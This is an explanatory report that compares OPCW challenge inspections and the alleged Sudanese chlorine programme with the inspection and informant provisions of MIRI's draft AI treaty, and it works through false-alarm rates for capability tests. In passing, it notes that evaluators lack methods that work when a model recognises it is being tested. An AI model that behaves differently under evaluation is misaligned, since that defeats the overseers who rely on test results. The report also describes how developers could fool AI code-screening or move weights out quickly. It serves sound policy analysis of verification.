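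### Routine and challenge inspections for chemicals

Inspections have accompanied the broad ban on chemical weapons for almost 30 years. According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, or about 320 a year. In these routine, cooperative visits, inspectors check whether a government's declarations are accurate, and what it declares depends largely on the treaty's schedules of chemicals.

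For unlisted chemicals such as chlorine, the ban depends on national police and courts, questions between governments, and challenge inspections. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party put its suspicions to another government, which has ten days to reply, or ask the Executive Council to seek an explanation. If the council has not resolved the matter within 60 days, the party can request a special session of all members. A party can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in any member state. The host may not refuse, and the council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

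Scher notes that, as of June 2026, no country had ever used this right, though suspicions of violations were common. The United States, for example, repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syria.

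Governments don't have to explain why they have never requested a challenge inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. A request is a formal accusation, it may expose the accuser's intelligence sources, and the other side can respond with a request of its own. The inspectors may also find nothing. Under the treaty's inspection procedure, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, the host can dispute the boundary of the site and take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let inspectors inside. The treaty does not let OPCW staff start an investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded members in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

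### Chlorine in Sudan

Sudan's army is accused of trying, beginning in 2024, to make weapons from chlorine, an unlisted chemical. allAfrica's *Leaked Intelligence Sheds New Light On Sudan Military's Alleged Chlorine Weapons Programme* (2026) describes more than 150 leaked records, photographs, videos and intercepts about the alleged effort. The New York Times's *Sudan Military Faces Scrutiny Over Chlorine Bombs* (2026) reports that some of the chlorine came from a civilian water treatment plant. The army denies all the allegations. Experts find the evidence compelling but say only independent checks on the ground could confirm it.

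The United States imposed sanctions in May 2025, according to Kagonye's *Sudan war*, without waiting for such checks. By July, Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau had sent Sudan questions under Article IX and received a response, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general offered Sudan technical help and asked governments to share what they knew (Sputnik, *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道*, 2026). The next day the member states left Sudan out of the new group of African states on the council that is examining the allegations (Matiashe, *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*, 2026). More than two years after the alleged programme began, apparently no outside inspector had confirmed or refuted it on site.

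The OPCW's inspectors are also short of money. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the organisation is missing a quarter of its yearly budget of €83 million, largely because the United States, the same government that punished Sudan, has not paid.

Investigators can take years even when they have a mandate. In 2020 an OPCW team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first time the OPCW's staff had formally charged a member state with using chemical weapons. In Ukraine, OPCW reports have confirmed violations along the front line three times, but in October 2025 governments were still asking the organisation to name those responsible, according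 to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

### Inspections and informants in the MIRI draft

MIRI's drafters modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but made them faster. The table compares that treaty with the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's website draft |
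|---|---|---|
| Answering another party's question | 10 days | 5 days, after acknowledging it within 36 hours |
| Starting a challenge inspection | Only a member state can ask | A party can ask, or the council can act on the agency's own analysis |
| Council vote | Three-quarters can stop it | A majority must approve it |
| Getting inside | Up to 108 hours after the team arrives | Within 24 hours of the agency's call |

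The voting rule in MIRI's draft makes an inspection easier to block than it is under the chemical treaty. The chemical treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it, whereas MIRI's draft requires eight of 15 members to vote for it. This kind of vote would be useless against either member of a two-member council with vetoes, such as the November 2025 report proposes, because each could veto an inspection of itself.

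The 24-hour deadline suits chips better than models. It is hard to remove 1,000 chips in a day, especially since officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. But a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a data link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in under two minutes. The draft's rules for those 24 hours do not mention data links.

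Informants may therefore matter more than inspectors. The draft protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations, along with their families. It cancels any contract that would silence them and requires parties to offer them asylum. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. He suggests financial rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The treaty's drafters worry that governments would see such rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

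The protection also covers people who report "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction". An engineer who thought a model under the cap posed such a risk could report it without first working out which article it broke.

The agency would have no spies of its own, so it would depend on what governments chose to share from their satellites, intercepts and agents. The draft forbids parties to interfere with one another's monitoring or to hide activities from it, and requires a special division of the agency to receive intelligence and keep it confidential. A government could still withhold information that might expose a source, or share only what embarrassed a rival.

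### How many alarms would be false

If informants report nothing, inspectors can test every model that developers declare. Suppose that developers declare 1,000 training runs in a year and that five of the resulting models cross the treaty's capability line. A test catches 90% of those five and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (All these figures are invented.)

The test flags 5 x 0.9 = 4.5 of the forbidden models on average, and 995 x 0.05 = 49.75 of the lawful ones. Inspectors therefore have about 54 alarms, of which four or five are real. In general, if p is the share of models over the line, s the share of those that the test catches and f the share of lawful models that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

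p x s / (p x s + (1 - p) x f).

Because forbidden models are so rare, a test that is 90% reliable would wrongly flag about 11 permitted models for every forbidden one it catches, so only 8% of the models it flags would be forbidden.

| Arrangement | Forbidden models flagged | Lawful models flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Forbidden models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% | 0.5 |
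| Second, independent test of flagged models | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% | 0.9 |
| Second test that repeats half of the false alarms | 4.1 | 24.9 | 14% | 0.9 |
| One test that needs a higher score to raise an alarm (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 38% | 2.0 |
| A higher treaty line that only one model crosses (test catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 0.9 | 5.0 | 15% | 0.1 |

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two tests built from similar questions would tend to make the same mistakes, so the follow-up should be a different kind of test, such as a week of supervised laboratory work with the model. Nuclear inspectors do something similar. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by redoing a facility's inventory, which is slow and expensive.

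Raising the score that triggers an alarm spares more lawful developers from false alarms but misses two of the five forbidden models. Raising the treaty's limit itself cuts the number of alarms from 54 to about six, but most are still false because breaches also become rarer. It also legalizes four models that the parties wanted to ban.

The result depends heavily on how many models crossed the line, which nobody would know. If 50 of the 1,000 models had done so instead of five, a positive result from the same single test would be right about half the time. The assumed catch rate of 90% may also be too high, since Scher notes that evaluators lack methods that work when a model recognises it is being tested. He concludes that test results can justify further investigation but cannot settle whether a breach took place.

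### Showing a model to foreigners

Thorough testing requires giving outside testers nearly full access, including the ability to train the model further and turn off its safeguards. A developer would worry that the testers might copy the weights, and a government would worry about what a rival could learn from the results. If the results showed that a model was excellent at breaking into networks, the rival would know what to defend against and perhaps what to steal.

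Article XIII of MIRI's website draft limits this exposure. The agency's own officials run the tests, at the agency's premises or in a monitored cluster. Other governments may receive only a summary, and they get no access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. But the agency's officials could still pass information to their home governments, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal. The website draft also allows different monitoring for military and intelligence computers. This makes the treaty easier to sign but leaves a gap in monitoring where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

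Inspections under a purpose criterion or an anti-circumvention clause could do a company more harm than a test of its model. To judge why a developer made a choice, inspectors must read its plans and code, which reveal its training methods. A dishonest inspector could memorize a method, but would need a storage device to steal the model's weights. If the method behind Case A leaked this way, every other developer could match the older model with a seventeenth of the computation, and the inspection would have weakened the cap it was meant to protect.

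Scher suggests using an AI system to screen code and experiment logs. It would report only possible violations, so human inspectors would never see the rest. Both sides would have to trust the system. A developer could try to fool it, and inspectors would need to know that it had examined the real code every time.

### Acting on a tip

Despite these difficulties, an unverifiable clause can still be useful. A law against theft lets police act on a report even though they don't routinely search every home for stolen goods, and a catch-all clause could work the same way. Suppose an engineer reveals that a company has built a model that can design pathogens, using less computation than the treaty's cap allows. If the treaty contains only the cap, the host government can reply that nobody has broken any rule. A catch-all clause would let other governments demand an answer, ask for an inspection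 and call for sanctions if the host refuses.

The chemical treaty gives this argument some support. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's schedules, so only the general purpose criterion gives other governments grounds to question Sudan about an alleged stockpile.

A positive test result is also far more reliable when a tip prompted the test. Suppose one in four credible tips is correct, and inspectors apply the hypothetical test to the models informants have named. A flagged model then has an 86% chance of being over the threshold, compared with 8% when inspectors test every model. A second, independent positive result raises the figure to 99%. The clause is therefore much easier to enforce if inspectors start from intelligence and use tests to check it.

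However, governments can act without good evidence, and a broad clause makes that easier to justify. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after citing intelligence about banned weapons that turned out not to exist. MIRI's website draft permits Protective Actions on "credible evidence" without saying how strong it must be. A state that acts must publish its reasons as soon as security permits, and the Executive Council reviews each action. But the draft does not require the review to come first, and a critical report would do little to remedy an air strike on the wrong data centre.

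A drafter could require stronger evidence for harsher responses. A credible tip would be enough to justify questions and an inspection. A tip confirmed by a test would be enough to halt a training run or stop people using a model. Sanctions would require a second test by a different team, or records that show a forbidden purpose. The use of force would require at least as much evidence as sanctions, plus proof that nothing milder would work in time.

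A government that had broken the treaty could try to stop this process by keeping inspectors away from the model. But MIRI's draft gives it 24 hours to let them in, and a missed deadline is easy to verify. Other governments might never agree on whether the model was dangerous, but they could hardly dispute that the host government had broken the rule on access.
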